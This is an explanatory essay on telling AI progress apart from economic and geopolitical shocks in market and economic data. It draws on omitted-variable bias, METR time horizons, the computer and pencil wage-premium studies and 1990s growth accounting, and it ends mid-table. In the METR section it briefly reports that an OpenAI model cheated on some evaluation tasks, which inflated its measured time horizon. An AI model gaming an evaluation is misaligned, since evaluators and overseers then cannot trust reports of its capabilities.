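# Separating AI progress from economic and geopolitical shocks in market and economic data

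## How economic indicators relate to AI progress

People who forecast artificial intelligence often use economic indicators, which are published data series treated as evidence about AI progress. These include the share prices of chipmakers and AI companies, the revenue those companies report, investment in data centres, and national figures for growth and employment. AI progress here means improvement in what AI systems can do or in the cost of doing it.

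Many things besides AI progress move the same indicators. AI shares can fall when a central bank raises interest rates, and a rush to import computers ahead of a tariff can distort that quarter's growth figures. In economics, a shock is an unexpected event that moves an indicator. Wars, elections and interest-rate decisions are shocks to the whole economy. An AI-sector shock, such as a new regulation, an accounting failure or a lender pulling out of a data-centre project, affects AI companies in particular without changing what any model can do. A forecaster using economic data to learn about the technology has to separate the effects of AI progress from the effects of shocks.

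### From capability to output

Improvements in AI reach the economy in stages. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note that lists public indicators of AI, bases the order of these stages on earlier general-purpose technologies, which spread through a whole economy as electricity did. First, capability improves and costs fall. Then firms adopt the technology and invest in it. Productivity and employment change measurably only after that. Outside events can affect every stage.

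A firm will adopt a model only if it does the job more cheaply than the alternative. Soto and colleagues divide the model's cost into the fixed cost of fitting it into the firm's systems, which outsiders can hardly observe, and the cost of running it, which depends on chips and memory. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, account for roughly 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory. Trouble at those two companies could therefore raise the price of AI everywhere and slow adoption, even if the models' capabilities did not change.

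Revenue is price times quantity, so it can be a misleading measure of AI progress. If AI companies cut prices to win customers, revenue can stagnate while use grows quickly. In a recession, customers trim their budgets and revenue falls for reasons unrelated to the product.

Companies build data centres for customers they expect in some years' time, often with borrowed money, so investment is sensitive to interest rates and lenders' confidence. Soto and colleagues note that a marked slowdown in AI investment could mean that firms have enough computing capacity or expect lower returns, but that financing conditions could also play a role. The level of AI investment is also hard to judge, because capital spending at the largest technology firms includes projects unrelated to AI and increasingly leaves out data centres that those firms lease.

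Output is the last indicator to reflect AI progress. Gross domestic product (GDP) includes spending on data centres and servers, but statisticians subtract imports, and much of the equipment comes from abroad. Productivity gains from earlier general-purpose technologies arrived years after the investment, so weak productivity figures today are poor evidence that today's models are weak.

Share prices can move years before revenue or output does, because they depend on what investors expect at all the later stages of this sequence, discounted at the current interest rate. In July 2026, Soto and colleagues observed that financial markets had responded strongly to changes in the story about AI, while data on output and jobs showed limited signs of a broad transformation.

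### The measurement equation

The problem fits on one line:

**indicator = a × AI progress + b × macroeconomic and geopolitical shocks + c × AI-sector shocks + error**

Every quantity here is a change over some period, such as a quarter. A forecaster needs *a*, which is how much the indicator moves per unit of AI progress when nothing else changes. The numbers *b* and *c* are the equivalent amounts for the two kinds of shock. The error term covers everything else, including measurement error.

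An invented example shows what goes wrong when someone compares the indicator with AI progress and ignores the shocks. Suppose the true *a* is 1, the true *b* is 2, and there are no AI-sector shocks or error. A positive outside shock, such as a cut in interest rates, raises the indicator.

| Quarter | AI progress | Outside shock | Indicator (1 × progress + 2 × shock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
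| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

In the two quarters without progress the indicator averages 0. In the two quarters with 2 units of progress it averages 4. The naive reading is that each unit of progress adds 2 to the indicator, which is double the truth. The reason is that the outside shock also averaged 0 in the first pair of quarters and 1 in the second, so half a unit of good outside news came along with each unit of progress. In general:

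**naive reading = a + b × co-movement = 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2**

Co-movement here means the average change in the outside shock that accompanies one unit of AI progress (the covariance of the two divided by the variance of progress). Economists call the resulting excess in the estimated effect of progress omitted-variable bias. The outside shock is a confounder, a second cause that moves at the same time as the one under study, so the two can be mistaken for each other.

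More data would not remove this bias. If the co-movement stays at 0.5, a thousand quarters of data will give a very precise estimate of 2, although the true effect is 1. The bias can also hide a real effect. If the co-movement is −0.5, for example because bad economic news tends to arrive alongside good models, the naive reading is 1 − 1 = 0. AI-sector shocks add their own bias, equal to *c* times their co-movement with progress.

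Economic indicators and AI progress are likely to move together to some extent. Low interest rates raise share prices and also help fund larger training runs. Governments sometimes restrict chip exports because models have improved. The AI boom is also only a few years old, so there are few quarters to compare, and progress can easily coincide with an unrelated event by chance.

### Two gaps

The AI component of a movement in an indicator is the part that would not have happened without news or change concerning AI. In the equation, it includes both the progress term and the AI-sector term. Inferring AI progress from an indicator therefore takes two steps. The first is to isolate the AI component by removing the effects of interest rates, tariffs and other non-AI factors. The second is to ask whether the technology changed or only the fortunes of the companies that sell it.

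A fall in AI shares can be specific to AI without reflecting any change in AI progress. Even after an analyst rules out interest rates and war, the cause could be a lawsuit, a failed bond sale or worry about valuations, none of which makes any model worse.

A fall in an indicator might even come from AI progress. Suppose a rival releases a model that matches the leaders' models at a fraction of the cost. This is progress by the definition above, because a given ability now costs less. But investors may conclude that the leaders will earn less and that the world will need fewer chips, and sell shares in both the leaders and the chipmakers, as they did with chipmakers in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. For such share prices, *a* is negative, at least for this kind of progress, so reading the fall as a slowdown would be a mistake.

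*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) argues that a technology can transform the economy and still attract too much capital while firms are installing it. Rising prices may then reflect both real progress and excess investment, and falling prices may reflect only the end of that excess. Investors may also buy shares for reasons that have little to do with expected profit. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against a future in which AI takes away their income. They cannot buy stakes in private AI companies, so they pay a premium for the listed ones. (AI agents wrote the paper apart from its preface, as part of an experiment by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board.) If real investors behave somewhat like this, AI shares could rise because people had become more afraid of losing income to AI, even in a month when no laboratory released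 anything. The model shows only that such a premium makes sense, not how much of any actual share price it explains.

### Building a counterfactual

To find the AI component, an analyst needs a counterfactual, which is an estimate of what the indicator would have done without the cause under study. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the analyst has to construct it. The assumption or design that lets the analyst attribute a movement to one cause rather than another is called the identification. In the table above, quarters 1 and 3 had the same outside shock, but progress differed by 2 units and the indicator differed by 2, which gives the true effect of 1 per unit of progress. This comparison works only because the table lists every shock, and real analysts never have such a list.

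Economists have several substitutes:

- A short window compares an indicator just before and just after an announcement, on the assumption that little else happened in those hours or days.
- A comparison group consists of firms or workers that AI touches less, and the analyst assumes that both groups would otherwise have moved alike.
- A past trend carries a series forward from before the AI boom and assigns the departure from it to AI.
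- A factor model estimates the common influences on many series at once, such as the movement of the whole stock market, and subtracts each series' usual response to them.
- A direct measure of technology, such as patents or the dates of model releases, lets the analyst check whether the indicator moves when the technology does.

All of these methods can fail, usually because an assumption is wrong. Soto and colleagues note that AI's share of US investment in computers can be approximated by extending the trend from before 2023, but the estimate grows less reliable with time because other developments since 2023 have also pushed investment off that trend. They raise a similar concern about comparison groups. Industries with a lot of work that AI could do, such as finance and information, may have had different productivity trends from other industries before AI arrived. If so, a widening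 gap between the two groups would be weak evidence of an effect from AI.

### Direct measures of capability

Since the gap between the AI component and AI progress concerns the technology, the natural check is to measure the technology. The best-known attempt comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

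**log-odds of success = α − β × log(human time)**

The 50% time horizon is the human time, meaning how long a task takes a human, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. This is where log(human time) equals α/β. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the agent can manage, and the agent itself usually works for much less than two hours.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the news site The Information for the update's main figures, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase a year.

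The growth rate of METR's time horizons looks more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

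The longest time horizons are the least reliable. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on its earlier set of tasks because, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR dropped those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR endorsed none of the three estimates. The November update adds longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

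The size of *a* in the measurement equation also depends on what counts as one unit of AI progress, so two analysts using different scales will get different values from the same share prices. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* goes further, arguing that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot measure how much better one is than another.

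If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, progress is about the same every month, so even a perfect measure of it could not explain why AI shares rise in one month and fall in the next. These swings must come from shocks, or from investors changing their minds about how long the trend will last and who will profit.

### Why forecasters use economic data as well

Benchmarks favour tasks with answers that a computer can check, and most paid work is messier. METR's November update included a test in which models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's own researchers. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, none of the designs was good enough to use, but some newer models reached "borderline above the bar", whereas all had been clearly below it a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong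 (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of capabilities.

The writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converts scores on Epoch's index into METR-style time horizons and compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios depend on that conversion and on which tasks employees give the models, so they deserve less trust than the finding that the benchmark horizons are longer.

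Revenue and adoption capture some of what benchmarks miss, because customers who keep paying have presumably found the product useful in ordinary work. Economic data also have practical advantages. A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models, while share prices change by the second and listed companies report revenue every quarter. Economic records also cover earlier technological booms, for which no comparable test scores exist.

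Investment shows what people with money at stake, some of whom have seen unreleased models, expect from AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, rates capital investment as a highly robust signal of the industry's belief in near-term progress, but warns that markets can be irrational. It gives a low rating to forecasts of AI's effect on GDP and jobs because economists, AI researchers and others disagree about how quickly the technology will spread.

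## Computers and pay: a wage premium that pencils shared

As computers spread through American workplaces during the 1980s, the pay gap between college and high-school graduates widened. Many economists suspected that computers had caused part of the widening. Their attempt to measure how using a computer at work affected pay is one of the simplest known cases of crediting a technology with a pay difference that largely had another source.

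### Krueger's regression

Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, asked whether workers who used a computer on the job earned more than otherwise similar workers who did not. The data came from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, which included questions about computers in October 1984 and October 1989. The share of workers who used a computer directly rose from 24.6 to 37.4 percent between those dates. For about 13,000 workers in each year, Krueger also had earnings, and fitted this equation:

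**log hourly wage = β × characteristics + α × computer + error**

The variable "computer" is 1 for a worker who uses one and 0 for a worker who does not. The number α is therefore the gap in log wages between users and non-users with the same listed characteristics. An α of 0.325, for example, means that users earn 38.4 percent more. The size of the premium depended on which characteristics Krueger held constant:

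| Held constant | 1984 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| Education, experience, sex, race, union membership and similar | 18.5% | 20.6% |
| The same, plus 8 broad occupations | 15.0% | 17.6% |
| The same, with 44 narrower occupations instead | 11.3% | 13.9% |
| The same, plus 48 industries | 9.0% | 11.4% |

The premium shrinks with almost every survey characteristic added to the estimate, and Krueger recognized that characteristics missing from the survey might explain more of it. Workers with computers might be more able, and might have earned more even without them.

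Krueger therefore ran several checks. People who used a computer only at home earned about 7 percent more than people who used none, while people who used one only at work earned 17.7 percent more. If computer use were just a sign of ability, Krueger argued, the two figures should have been equal. Among secretaries, computer users earned 9 percent more in 1989. Krueger also telephoned temporary-employment agencies, and 83 of them answered at least some of the questions. On average, they put the hourly pay of a secretary with computer skills at $12.77, against $9.14 for an identical secretary without them.

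Krueger tentatively concluded that using a computer raised pay by 10 to 15 percent. The extra pay for each year of education rose by about 1.0 percentage point between 1984 and 1989, but by only 0.64 points when the regression included computer use. Computers could thus "account" for 37 percent of the rise, or about half of it when the regression let the computer premium grow with education.

### Pencils, telephones and chairs

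DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The returns to computer use revisited*, ran the same kind of regression on three large surveys of German employees, from 1979, 1985–86 and 1991–92, and found a computer premium very similar to the American one. In the last survey, computer users earned about a third more than non-users before any controls.

The German surveys also recorded which other tools people used at work, so DiNardo and Pischke could estimate a wage premium for each tool as they had for computers. Workers who used calculators, telephones, or pens and pencils earned large premiums, and so did those who sat while working. When DiNardo and Pischke entered all the tools into one regression, the computer premium shrank in every survey.

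Almost any adult can use a pencil, so employers have no reason to pay extra for the skill. The pencil premium must come from something else pencil users share, probably the kind of job they do. Better-paid jobs tend to come with a desk, a chair, a telephone and, by the 1980s, a computer. The type of job is then a confounder, and its effect on pay shows up in the coefficient on whichever tool the analyst includes in the regression.

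In an invented example, desk jobs pay 0.20 more in log wages than other jobs, whatever tools they involve. The share of desk jobs is 60 percentage points higher among pencil users than among non-users, and 75 points higher among computer users than among non-users. Pencils have no effect on pay, and computers have a true effect of 0.02.

- Estimated pencil premium = 0 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12
- Estimated computer premium = 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.17

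A researcher who saw only the second line would conclude that computers raise pay by about 17 percent, when they raise it by 2.

This example also shows that the pencil result is a poor guide to the size of the computer effect. Subtracting one estimate from the other gives 0.05, which is still more than twice the true effect, because computers and pencils are not equally concentrated in desk jobs. With other numbers, the subtraction could underestimate the effect. DiNardo and Pischke showed that the method gives a premium where none can exist, which does not establish that the computer premium was zero.

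The pencil result also doesn't rule out an effect of computers on the pay of people who don't use them. If firms that install computers need more graduates to make use of what the machines produce, the pay of graduates in general will rise. Comparing users with non-users misses this because both groups gain. The economist Kevin Lang made this objection to DiNardo and Pischke in 2002. *Computing Inequality* (Autor, Katz and Krueger, 1998) had already studied industries, and found that most of the growth in demand for college graduates came from a rising share of skilled workers within narrowly defined industries. However, the timing fits poorly with computers as the main cause. *Computers and the Wage Structure* (Levy Economics Institute) reports that most of the growth in US wage inequality since 1979 took place in the early 1980s, and that only about a quarter of workers used a computer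 in 1984.

### When the pencil premium disappeared

In *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, Spitz-Oener (2007) repeated the German analysis on the 1998–99 round of the same survey and got a different result. Pencil users earned only 5.7 percent more before any controls. After controlling for personal characteristics and job tasks, she found that the pencil premium was statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the computer premium was still about 12 percent. Adding controls for 77 occupations reduced the computer premium to about 8 percent.

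This result supports the computer premium less than it appears to. In 1979 pencil users and computer users worked in much the same occupations, such as office work and sales. By the late 1990s, as Spitz-Oener reports, pencil users were more often mechanics, electricians and nurses, and 92 percent of the employees surveyed used a pencil. Using a pencil was no longer a sign of a well-paid desk job, so pencil use could no longer be used to test whether the regression was picking up desk jobs. In the regression with all the tools together, calculators and sitting down still had significant premiums in 1998–99, although employers presumably do not pay people for sitting.

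Spitz-Oener's explanation, which the paper calls speculative, is that computers took over routine tasks and left their users with more analytical and interpersonal work, which employers pay more for. If so, computers did cause part of the premium, but by changing what workers do rather than because employers pay for computer skills.

### Following the same workers

A better way to remove differences between people is to observe each person twice, before and after they start using a computer. Subtracting one year's wage from the other removes the effect of anything constant about the person, such as ability or schooling. Suppose one worker earns $11.60 an hour before getting a computer and $11.83 afterwards, while a colleague without one earns $10.00 in both years. A survey in the second year would show an 18 percent premium for the computer user, but comparing each worker's wages over time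 gives a premium of 2 percent.

Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz (1997), in *New Technologies, Wages and Worker Selection*, found that French computer users earned 15 to 20 percent more than non-users, but had already earned more before they used computers. They estimated the return to using a computer at about 2 percent, and at most 4 percent after allowing for errors in the data. In Germany, de New and Schmidt (1999), in *Money for Nothing and Your Chips for Free?*, found a premium of around 7 percent when they compared different workers in 1997, and about 1 percent when they followed the same workers from 1984 to 1997.

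This method relies on people who start or stop using a computer, but employers seldom cut people's pay for stopping, so combining the two groups pulls the estimate towards zero. Zoghi and Pabilonia (2006), in *Which Workers Gain Upon Adopting a Computer?*, measured this effect using a Canadian survey that interviewed employees in two successive years. The standard method gave a return of 1.4 percent. Among people who had no computer in the first year, comparing those who then got one with those who did not gave a return of 3.4 percent. This fell to 3.0 percent after allowing for recent promotions and changes of occupation, because a new computer sometimes arrives along with a better job. Their preferred estimate, which also allows for differences between workplaces, is 3.6 percent.

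Gains varied widely around the average. Canadians with an advanced degree who got a computer gained 12.9 percent more than equally educated colleagues who did not, while those with no more than a high-school education gained nothing measurable. Dolton and Makepeace (2004), in *Computer Use and Earnings in Britain*, found similar variation among British workers. The usual before-and-after estimates were small or insignificant, but some people earned a substantial premium.

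These studies put the direct return for an average worker at between 1 and 4 percent, well below Krueger's 10 to 15 percent. Even the lower figures are uncertain. The Canadian data cover only the first year after adoption, so they would miss a gain that took longer to arrive. Subtracting one year's wage from another does not remove the effect of an unrecorded skill if employers started to value that skill more highly in the meantime.

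### The placebo test

DiNardo and Pischke's use of the pencil is a placebo test, named after the medical term for a treatment with no active ingredient. The researcher repeats the procedure on something that cannot affect the outcome and checks whether an effect appears anyway. If it does, the procedure can show an effect where none exists, so the original estimate is much weaker evidence.

The false cause can be another tool, like the pencil here, or another date. An analyst who thinks an event moved a series can run the same calculation on days when nothing happened, as later work on AI model releases and bond yields does. The analyst can also keep the cause and test an outcome it could not have affected.

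A placebo is useful only if it shares the suspected confounder. Zoghi and Pabilonia found no premium for workers who started using cash registers, sales terminals and scanners, which fits their view that the computer premium is a return to skill. But firms give cash registers to shop staff, so this result can't test whether computers go to workers who were already advancing. The pencil was a good placebo in 1979 because people used pencils and computers at the same desks, but it was a poor one twenty years later.

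At the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, about one harmless placebo in twenty will appear to have an effect by chance. A researcher who can find many placebos does better to estimate the effect of each one and see whether the suspected cause stands out.

### A placebo test for an AI wage premium

A forecaster might use pay as an indicator of AI progress, reasoning that people with better tools produce more and earn more. According to *Who Benefits from AI?*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, an analysis by Anthropic found that workers in the occupations most exposed to AI earn 47 percent more on average than those in the least exposed. Exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or change.

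The 47 percent is a raw gap, like Krueger's 38 percent. People with graduate degrees make up 17 percent of the most exposed group and 4.5 percent of the unexposed, so education must explain some of it. The forecaster can estimate how much of the gap has nothing to do with generative AI by using a placebo date, applying today's exposure scores to wages from 2019, before ChatGPT existed. If the 47 percent is treated as a 2026 figure and the 2019 gap turns out to be 44 percent, the relative pay of exposed workers has risen by only about 2 percent (1.47 ÷ 1.44 ≈ 1.02).

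Even that 2 percent may not be due to AI, so the forecaster checks the previous seven years. If the gap was 41 percent in 2012, it also grew by about 2 percent between 2012 and 2019, when chatbots could not have been the cause. The earlier trend would then account for all of the later growth, leaving none to attribute to AI. (The figures for 2012 and 2019 are invented.) The forecaster could also test a placebo cause by scoring occupations on how much they use video calls and checking whether that score predicts pay as well as AI exposure does.

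Economists who study AI exposure and hiring face the same problem, and researchers have begun to run such tests. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) includes a "pre-AI placebo" that uses late-2021 data on occupations.

The choice of comparison can change whether AI exposure appears to raise or lower wages. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, found that exposure predicts slightly higher wages. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, linked a move from low to high exposure with a 4.9 percent fall in wages. Koll, Li and Tavares (2026), in *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, compared job advertisements for the same occupation at the same firm and in the same county. Those asking for newly emerging skills, some of them in AI, offered 2 to 4 percent more. This is a much closer comparison than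 Krueger's, though a firm may still ask for new skills mainly in its more senior posts.

Even a reliable estimate of AI's effect on pay would be a poor measure of AI progress. As Krueger pointed out about computers, a new technology can raise skilled workers' pay by making them more productive or lower it by replacing them, so *a* in the measurement equation could have either sign. The computer premium did not track technical progress in the 1980s either. The price of a microcomputer of given quality fell by 28 percent a year between 1982 and 1988, while the premium in Krueger's regressions rose by about two percentage points in the five years after 1984.

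## The late-1990s boom and what was credited to computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Fifteen years later most economists credited computers with reviving productivity growth. US labour productivity (output per hour worked) grew by 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and by 2.7 percent a year from 1995 to 2000. Investment in information technology (IT) grew by 24 percent a year after inflation over the same five years, according to *IT Investment* (2005), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco Economic Letter. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology shares, rose about fivefold between mid-1995 and March 2000, then lost more than three-quarters of its value by October 2002.

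The rest of the economy was booming too. Gordon (2000) pointed out in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* that unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.2 percent between 1995 and 1999, and that short-term interest rates at the start of 2000 were no higher than five years earlier. A busy economy with cheap credit raises investment, share prices and productivity whether or not computers improve.

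### Growth accounting

To divide the credit, economists used growth accounting, a method that Solow introduced in 1957. It splits output growth into the part due to more labour, the part due to more capital, and a remainder:

**output growth = labour share × labour growth + capital share × capital growth + total factor productivity growth**

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to workers and to owners of capital, typically about two-thirds and one-third. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the growth that remains after counting the inputs. It includes gains from better technology and management, but also any errors in the other terms.

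Suppose output grows by 4 percent, hours worked by 2 percent and the stock of capital by 5 percent. Labour contributes ⅔ × 2 = 1.3 points and capital ⅓ × 5 = 1.7 points, which leaves 1.0 point for TFP. Output per hour grows by 4 − 2 = 2 percent. Half of that comes from TFP and half from capital deepening, the increase in capital per hour worked (⅓ × (5 − 2) = 1.0).

Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007), in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, applied a more detailed version to the US private economy. They separated IT capital from other capital, and TFP gains in making IT from TFP gains elsewhere. They also included labour quality, which rises when the workforce becomes more educated or experienced. The figures are in percentage points a year, and the other lines in each column sum to the first, apart from rounding.

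| | 1973–1995 | 1995–2000 | 2000–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.49 | 2.70 | 3.09 |
| Capital deepening, IT | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.63 |
| Capital deepening, other | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Labour quality | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| TFP in making IT | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| TFP elsewhere | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.77 |

Labour productivity grew 2.70 percent a year in 1995–2000. Capital deepening contributed 1.51 percentage points of that, TFP 1.00 and labour quality 0.19. IT contributed 1.59 points, or 59 percent of productivity growth, through IT capital deepening and TFP growth in IT production. The rise in IT's contribution accounts for almost 80 percent of the speed-up since 1973–1995.

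The IT capital line is estimated indirectly, because nobody observes how much income a firm's computers earn. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, inferred it by assuming that all types of capital earn the same return after costs, which was about 4 percent in 1997. A personal computer also lost about 30 percent of its value a year to depreciation and 34 percent to falling prices, so it had to bring in 68 percent of its value each year to be worth owning. By this method, computer hardware earned only 1.4 percent of all income in 1991–95. Its stock grew by 17.5 percent a year, so it contributed 0.014 × 17.5 ≈ 0.24 percentage points to annual output growth. In 1996–99 its income share was 1.8 percent, its stock grew by 36 percent a year, and its contribution reached 0.62 points.

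Growth accounting infers the computers' contribution from what firms spent on them, assuming that firms spent sensibly. If half the machines had sat unused, it would still have credited them in full, and the waste would have appeared elsewhere as weak total factor productivity (TFP). The method also counts purchases the same whether firms made them because computers had improved or because their own share prices had soared.

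The figure for TFP in making IT comes mostly from prices. If chip prices collapse while chipmakers' input costs hold steady, the makers must be getting more efficient or they would go bankrupt. On this reasoning, Oliner and Sichel estimated that TFP in semiconductors grew by 45 percent a year in 1996–99, up from 23 percent in 1991–95. But weak demand also pushes prices down, and the financial crises of 1997–98 in Asia and Latin America had probably weakened demand for chips. To check for this, Oliner and Sichel looked at Intel's profit margin, which a slump in demand should have squeezed. It had widened, from an average of 20 percent in 1990–95 to 25 percent in 1996–99. They called the evidence far from definitive, but checking margins is a sensible way to tell a shock from technical progress.

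### Oliner and Sichel against Gordon

In the mid-1990s, Oliner and Sichel, who worked at the Federal Reserve Board, and Jorgenson and Stiroh found that computers contributed little to growth because firms did not yet own many. In 2000 both pairs reached a different conclusion. Jorgenson and Stiroh attributed about 55 percent of productivity growth in 1995–98 to IT. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the increase in productivity growth between the first and second halves of the decade to IT.

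Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, accepted most of these figures for computers but disagreed about the rest of the speed-up. In an upswing firms are slow to hire, so for a while the same staff produce more. Gordon estimated that hours account for only about three-quarters of any growth in output above trend, and output per hour for the other quarter. That gain in output per hour should disappear when the boom ends.

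To calculate the cyclical part of the speed-up, Gordon needed to know how fast output would have grown without the boom. He chose the trend that best fitted the behaviour of hours, assuming that inflation would stay stable with unemployment at 5 percent. On this basis, 0.54 points of the speed-up were cyclical. If inflation would stay stable with unemployment at 4.5 percent, the trend would be 0.11 points faster and the cyclical part correspondingly smaller.

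| Points a year | Oliner and Sichel | Gordon |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up to explain | 1.05 (since 1991–95) | 1.35 (since 1972–95) |
| Temporary effect of the boom | not estimated | 0.54 |
| Using computers and other IT | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Making computers and their chips | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Everything else | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The two accounts nearly agree about computers, to which Oliner and Sichel credit 0.72 points and Gordon 0.62. Oliner and Sichel also allow for improvement in the rest of the economy, but Gordon attributes his remaining 0.19 points to changes in how statisticians measured prices and to slightly better-educated labour. That leaves no gain from computers making other industries more inventive or better organised.

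Gordon then removed durable manufacturing, the 12 percent of the economy that makes computers, machinery and similar goods. In the remaining 88 percent, the speed-up after all corrections was 0.05 points, less than the new computers should have added through capital deepening alone. So either TFP growth in most of the economy had slowed for some other reason, or the computers there were yielding almost no return.

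Oliner and Sichel replied that they had set out to explain actual growth, and that separating trend from cycle is difficult in the middle of an expansion. They also noted that a 1999 version of Gordon's paper had credited computer manufacturing with the entire improvement in the trend. After the government revised its national accounts, Gordon's estimate of the improvement rose from about 0.3 to 0.5 points, and computer manufacturing no longer accounted for all of it.

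### Revised data and the years after 2000

The government's first estimate of US productivity growth in 1996, published in early 1997, was 0.8 percent. A year later the estimate was 1.9 percent, partly because a new survey had lowered the estimate of hours worked, and by 2007 it was 2.7 percent. The first ten estimates for 1996 had a standard deviation of 0.58 points, nearly as much as everything Gordon attributed to computers. In response to the data, the Congressional Budget Office raised its ten-year projection of productivity growth from 1.2 percent a year in January 1997 to 2.7 percent in January 2001.

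Productivity growth after 2000 was hard to attribute to either the boom or computers. The economy went into recession in 2001, and IT investment fell by nearly 11 percent that year. If the boom had inflated productivity, growth in output per hour should have slowed, but it rose to 3.09 percent a year in 2000–2005. But IT's share of that growth had shrunk to a third, and IT explained only 24 percent of the increase from the 1973–1995 rate.

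Capital deepening outside IT nearly doubled, although business investment had stopped growing. Jorgenson and colleagues traced the increase to a fall in hours worked, which left more capital for each remaining hour. They found the jump in TFP outside IT harder to explain. It might have been cyclical, or firms under pressure might have cut costs. The computers bought in the late 1990s might also have raised productivity only once firms had reorganised their work around them. On this last possibility, they cite research by Susanto Basu and John Fernald that links TFP growth to IT investment made some years earlier.

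Slow growth returned in the mid-2000s, according to Jorgenson, Ho and Jon Samuels in a volume from the Cato Institute, a think tank. Both sides had credited computers with about 0.6 or 0.7 points a year of the revival. That estimate has held up reasonably well for the late 1990s, but it was a poor guide to the next decade.

### The Year 2000 problem

Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Firms spent heavily to repair or replace their systems before the end of 1999. This spending makes IT investment a misleading indicator of progress in computing, because the deadline came from an old programming habit rather than from improvements in computers.

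A deadline also moves spending from one year to another. Suppose a firm normally spends $100 million a year on computers and brings $10 million of its 2000 purchases forward to 1999. It spends $110 million in 1999 and $90 million in 2000. Its investment grows by 10 percent and then falls by 18 percent, although its total spending over the two years is unchanged.

No solid figures exist for total Y2K spending, so its share of the boom is uncertain. Gordon later listed Y2K among the one-off factors that had exaggerated the importance of IT. Spending on computers and software did slow in 2000, as one would expect if firms had bought early. But investment by communications companies surged that year, and the steep fall in IT investment came in 2001, well over a year after the deadline. Given their size and timing, the Y2K repairs are unlikely to have been the main cause of either the boom or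 the bust.

### Internet traffic

Communications companies were investing in the belief that their customers were multiplying very quickly. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce repeated an estimate by UUNET, one of the largest internet backbone operators, that traffic doubled every 100 days. Others said it doubled every three or four months. As late as the autumn of 2000, the head of Level 3, which built fibre-optic networks, told financial analysts that this growth proved the supply of fibre could not meet demand.

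Simple arithmetic should have ruled out the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Doubling at that rate multiplies traffic by 16 in a year and by almost 17 million in six years. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, applied that six-year factor to the traffic recorded at the end of 1994. By the end of 2000, even with a generous estimate of 500 million users, each user would have had to receive about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most of them had modems that could receive 28 thousand bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

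Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, had already measured the growth rate with a colleague. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) put it at about 100 percent a year, and *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) extended the estimates to 2000. Their figures for traffic on US backbones each December are below, next to what the 100-day claim would have implied from 1996 onward.

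| Terabytes a month | Measured | Doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
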